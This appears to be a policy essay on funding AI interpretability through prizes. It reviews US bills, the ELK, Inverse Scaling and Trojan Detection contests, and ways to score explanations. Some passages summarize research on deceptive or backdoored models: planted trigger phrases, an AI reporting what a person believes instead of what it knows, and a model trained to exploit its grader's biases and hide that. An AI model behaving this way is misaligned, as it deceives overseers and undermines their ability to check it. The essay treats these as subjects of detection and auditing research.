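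A second proposal would put NSF in charge of AI prizes. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026) summarizes a bill under which NSF would award at least $1 million in each competition, and at least $10 million in one on cancer. Most of the listed subjects are uses of AI in fields such as health and energy. Explainability is also listed, but NSF would not have to hold a competition on it. Booker's office didn't mention explainability when it announced the bill.

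The Grand Challenges bill has stricter measurement requirements than S. 3336. Before each contest, NSF would have to write a problem statement, targets, success metrics and a procedure for checking results. If NSF couldn't do this for explainability, it would find out before anyone had spent time on an entry. The bill would also let NSF raise prize money from companies and nonprofits, as long as their support doesn't influence who wins.

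Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii proposed a different approach in 2025, in an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*, would have given DARPA 90 days to identify basic research that could improve the testing of AI models before use, including ways to analyze their internals and detect hidden behavior. DARPA would also have had to start research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by how its internal parts work. It would have shared unclassified results and reported to Congress within a year. The amendment did not specify a sum of money. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later.

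The amendment doesn't seem to have made it into the final act, which became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers the act's main AI sections, and none of them directs DARPA to study interpretability. The closest research provision is section 224, which allows the Pentagon to set up institutes for foundational AI problems, according to ETO, a data project at Georgetown University.

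Congress did require more testing. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces a section that gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must then use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework has to cover performance, documentation, testing procedures and security, but the section doesn't mention understanding how a model reaches its outputs. The Pentagon will therefore have to judge its systems largely by their behavior. The research that Schatz wanted might have given it a better way to judge them.

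AI Forge now does much of what Schatz asked for, but no law requires it. DARPA could end the program on its own if priorities change, though it couldn't ignore an instruction from Congress to report on interpretability.

The House and Senate each released a version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on December 8, 2026, with some differences still to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The research title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on prizes for biotechnology and another on prizes for military purchasing needs, but none on interpretability. Its only section on AI security covers a pilot program for software that monitors how well AI systems' data is protected.

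Earlier drafts had the same emphasis. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted security standards for AI agents. Congress is evidently willing to fund prizes for military research and is worried about AI security, but it hasn't yet created a prize for AI security research.

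### A prize for ideas: Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Private funders have run contests much like the ones proposed in S. 3336. In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge.

ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while a person looking at the screen believes it is still there. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows. But an AI could learn to report what a person would believe instead. The two kinds of AI give the same answers whenever the person is right, so researchers can't tell them apart using examples that people have labeled.

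Contestants sent in written proposals, and ARC's researchers tried to think of a case where each one would produce the wrong kind of AI. ARC received 197 proposals in about six weeks and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. No proposal solved the problem or won the full $50,000.

This was a cheap way to collect ideas, but it depended on contestants trusting the judgment of a few experts, who had defined the problem and also decided who had made progress on it. A federal department would find that arrangement hard to defend if a losing contestant complained.

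The problem has probably had more influence than the winning entries. Later in 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They gave a model both possible answers to a yes-or-no question and searched its internal activity for a signal that behaved like truth, meaning that the probabilities for the two answers added up to one. The method used no labeled answers, yet it was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

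A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other signals pass the same test. When they added irrelevant words to the questions, the method often tracked those words instead of the answers. A judge who had seen only the first paper might well have given it a large prize.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier of the models' internal activity closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. This is real progress, but the researchers knew the right answers, and ARC was concerned about cases where no person does.

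### A prize for failures: Inverse Scaling

Language models usually improve as they grow. In June 2022, researchers at New York University and elsewhere launched the Inverse Scaling Prize to find tasks on which bigger models do worse. Such tasks could help developers spot problems that more computing power won't fix.

Contestants submitted sets of questions, and the organizers ran them on models of increasing size from several families. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet was good. For example, a man might accept a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happen to win. The bet was still bad, since on average it would lose him $89.50. But the prompt began with examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, and larger models were more likely to conclude that a bet was good because it had paid off.

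The organizers offered $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000, but no entry met their standard for the larger prizes. They awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, for a total of $55,000, or 22% of the pool. A private sponsor can withhold most of its prize money without embarrassment, but a federal agency that did so might have trouble explaining to Congress that the contest had worked as intended, and so might be tempted to lower the standard.

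Some of the results didn't last long. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested a larger model on all 11 tasks and reported in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* that performance still fell steadily with size on only four. On six others, it fell and then recovered. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered every question in the betting task correctly.

The contest was still useful despite those reversals. Its organizers published the tasks, so others could check them within months, and the results corrected an easy mistake in extrapolating from small models. Researchers have also reused the idea. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. But if Homeland Security had paid $5 million for the original tasks, many of them would have been out of date within a year.

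### A prize for finding triggers: the Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, which academic researchers and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran in 2022 and 2023, is the closest private counterpart to IARPA's TrojAI. It offered $50,000 in prizes in 2022, when it used image classifiers, and $30,000 in 2023, when it used language models.

In the second edition, the organizers planted many triggers in a model, each of which made it produce a particular sentence. They gave contestants the sentences and asked them to find the triggers. They scored answers on whether a proposed trigger made the model produce the sentence and on how closely it matched the planted one.

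Contestants did much better on the first score than on the second. They found ways to force the output, but Narek Maloyan and colleagues reported in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the best methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers the organizers had planted. Guessing sentences similar to the organizers' examples would have recovered roughly as many.

This is the most useful result of the three contests for anyone designing an interpretability prize. If the organizers had scored only whether a trigger worked, the field would have appeared to be doing well. They also scored whether contestants found the planted trigger, and those scores showed that it wasn't. This second measure has a flaw, because an unplanned trigger that works is a real weakness, and a contestant who reports one deserves some credit.

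Other researchers have also used the contest's second track, in which people tried to make models produce harmful text. The contest's organizers drew on that track for *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test of automated attacks and defenses.

### What economists have measured

The sponsors of the Grand Challenges bill argue that prizes are cost-effective because they "pay only for success" and attract people from many disciplines. Economists have tested parts of this argument.

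*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, examines the annual farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. For part of that time the society rotated the subjects on a fixed schedule, which makes it easier to tell whether the prizes caused innovation or the society chose subjects that inventors were already working on. They found that prizes drew in many more contestants and were followed by better patents in the same fields, and that this gain was not just existing work shifted from other subjects. They also found that medals had a larger effect than money.

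That is encouraging for a program with only $1 million a year per contest. But a Victorian manufacturer could print a medal in its advertisements to sell more plows. Interpretability researchers have no comparable product to advertise, though a federal award might help them get an academic job or attract investors.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), by Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani, uses records of 9,661 software contests to study how many people a sponsor should admit. Contestants tried less hard when they had more rivals, because they were less likely to win. But having more contestants also raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. This benefit outweighed the loss of effort on uncertain problems, but not on routine ones.

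For example, suppose each of ten contestants has a 2% chance of a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. With 100 contestants who are each half as likely to succeed because they put in less work, that chance rises to 63%. Interpretability is among the most uncertain kinds of research, so this study supports a competition open to all. However, 99 of the 100 contestants would receive nothing, which is a reason to pay some of them partway through.

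In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Lakhani studied who won when companies posted 166 scientific problems online for anyone to solve. More than 12,000 scientists took part. People were more likely to win when the problem was far from their own field. Women, whom the researchers describe as often outside the scientific establishment, did significantly better than men.

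This supports the sponsors' claim that prizes draw in outsiders, and interpretability could benefit from them. NSF's safety grants went mostly to people who already worked on proofs and control systems. But an outside chemist can solve a chemical problem with a good idea and a description of what the company needs, while an outsider to AI needs access to a large model and time to learn the tools. A contest could provide both through NDIF.

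All three studies covered prizes whose sponsors could recognize success, which is an important limitation here. Judges could try the farm machines in a field, software contests had test cases, and companies knew what a solution to their problem had to do. The studies show that prizes can work under those conditions, but they provide much less evidence about prizes whose sponsors can't recognize success.

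### Nobody agrees on when a model has been understood

The AI Cyber Challenge could score seven systems in days because a crash showed that a bug was real. Interpretability has no equivalent test. If a contestant explains that a model rejected a mortgage application because of the applicant's debts, the judges need a way to check whether that is true. They can't compare the explanation with a known answer, because the prize is needed only if nobody yet knows how the model works.

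Judges could ask experts which explanation is most convincing, but people have been convinced by saliency maps that mostly traced the outline of the object. Judges could also test whether an explanation helps users, as DARPA did in its Explainable AI program. This is useful, but it requires many participants, and an explanation can help with one task while being wrong about the model. Researchers have proposed several measures that are more objective.

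#### Finding something the organizers planted

Prize organizers can train a model to have a hidden behavior and see who finds it, knowing the right answer because they planted it. A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, did this with an image classifier. Contestants had to produce images or descriptions that would help ordinary online workers identify the planted triggers. The entries set a record on an existing benchmark, but the organizers concluded that helping people find triggers reliably was still hard.

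Anthropic's researchers tried a more ambitious version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

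The result suggests that access to more than a chat window helps, but it doesn't show that interpretability was the reason. The training data included documents about the biases, and a team that searched them could learn a lot without understanding the model's internals. A contest on interpretability would have to withhold the training data. It would also have to limit guesses, because a contestant who listed 200 suspicious behaviors for every model would eventually name the right one.

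Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because organizers tend to plant them in similar ways. TrojAI's detectors often failed when a new round of hidden test models departed from the earlier pattern. A team that finds the planted behavior has explained one thing about the model and may know nothing about the thousands of other behaviors that affect its users.

#### Predicting where a model will fail

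The judges could instead ask contestants to predict a model's mistakes. The advantages over planting something are that the mistakes are real and the judges can collect as many as they want.

Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* was a contest of this kind, open from September to November 2026. Contestants submitted code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a test question correctly, and the organizers checked the predictions against answers they had never released. The contest offered no cash, but the best teams could present their work and be named as authors on a paper. The top ten had to publish their code.

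It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, someone who always predicts 80% scores (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16.

Now suppose half the questions are easy, and the model answers 98% of those correctly and 62% of the hard ones. A contestant who can tell the easy questions from the hard ones, and predicts 98% or 62% accordingly, scores about 0.13. The contestant can do this by learning about the questions, while learning practically nothing about the model.

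A third contestant discovers that the model gets only 10% of the hard questions right when they contain the word "not", and 97% when they don't. If two-fifths of the hard questions contain the word, this contestant scores about 0.04, which is excellent, and a developer could act on the finding. But the score would be the same whether the contestant found the pattern inside the model or just by reading a list of its wrong answers.

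Whether this matters depends on what the sponsor wants. A hospital choosing a model mainly cares about when it will fail. But patterns in past answers are a poor guide to new situations, and one reason to study a model's internals is to learn about failures that haven't happened yet. A contest could test whether a method predicts such failures by drawing the hidden questions from a different subject than the practice ones.

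#### Calculating what a network will do

For ARC's second contest, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, asked contestants for an algorithm that reads a network's weights and estimates its average output over random inputs. The contest does not address human understanding. Later rounds have at least $100,000 in prizes.

The first networks take in 256 numbers, pass them through eight hidden layers and output 256 numbers, using about 590,000 weights. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs. Someone who could work out the average from the weights might need much less computing.

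This matters for safety because rare failures are very hard to find by sampling. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs will almost certainly miss it. A method that calculates from the model's weights might, in principle, estimate the risk even if no test run has produced a failure.

The scoring is highly objective, since the organizers can run the network as many times as they need to find the true average. But Hilton and colleagues use networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so contain no concepts, such as a wheel or a lie, to find. A winning algorithm might not work on a trained model, and even if it did, it would produce a number without explaining the reasons behind it. The contest would also have trouble qualifying under S. 3336, which calls for research relevant to products that people use.

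#### Recovering a known program

In *Tracr* (2023), David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to make networks whose workings are known in advance. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and the group's software converts it into the weights of a small network built like a language model. Prize organizers can give contestants the network and check whether they recover each step of the program.

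This comes closest to testing for a full explanation. But the converted networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a contestant could win with a method that works only on tidy networks. It is still a good way to eliminate bad methods early, because a method that can't explain a sorting program has little chance of explaining a frontier model.

#### Paying for what the internals add

None of these measures separates insight into a model's internals from other kinds of cleverness, but a contest could do so by giving two groups the same models and the same time. One group would have interpretability tools, and the other could only ask the models questions and read their answers. The organizers would then pay for the difference in results. In the example above, if the best outsider had also found the problem with "not" and scored 0.04, a contestant with access to the internals would have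 to beat that score to win anything.

In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, then the field's most popular tool for splitting a model's activity into readable features, were worse than a much simpler classifier at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. As a result, the team reduced its work on the tool. Many earlier papers had shown that the features looked meaningful, but far fewer had checked whether a simpler method worked as well.

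Running two groups costs more, and the outcome depends on how skilled the people in each group are, so the organizers would have to assign people at random and repeat the test on many models. The test also can't establish that a model is safe, because if both groups miss a backdoor, the difference between them is zero.

Homeland Security could test how easily its measures can be gamed before it offers large prizes. S. 3336 allows several phases, so in the first the department could publish a proposed scoring rule with a few test models and pay people who get high scores with methods that explain nothing. Fifty such methods, at $10,000 each, would cost $500,000.
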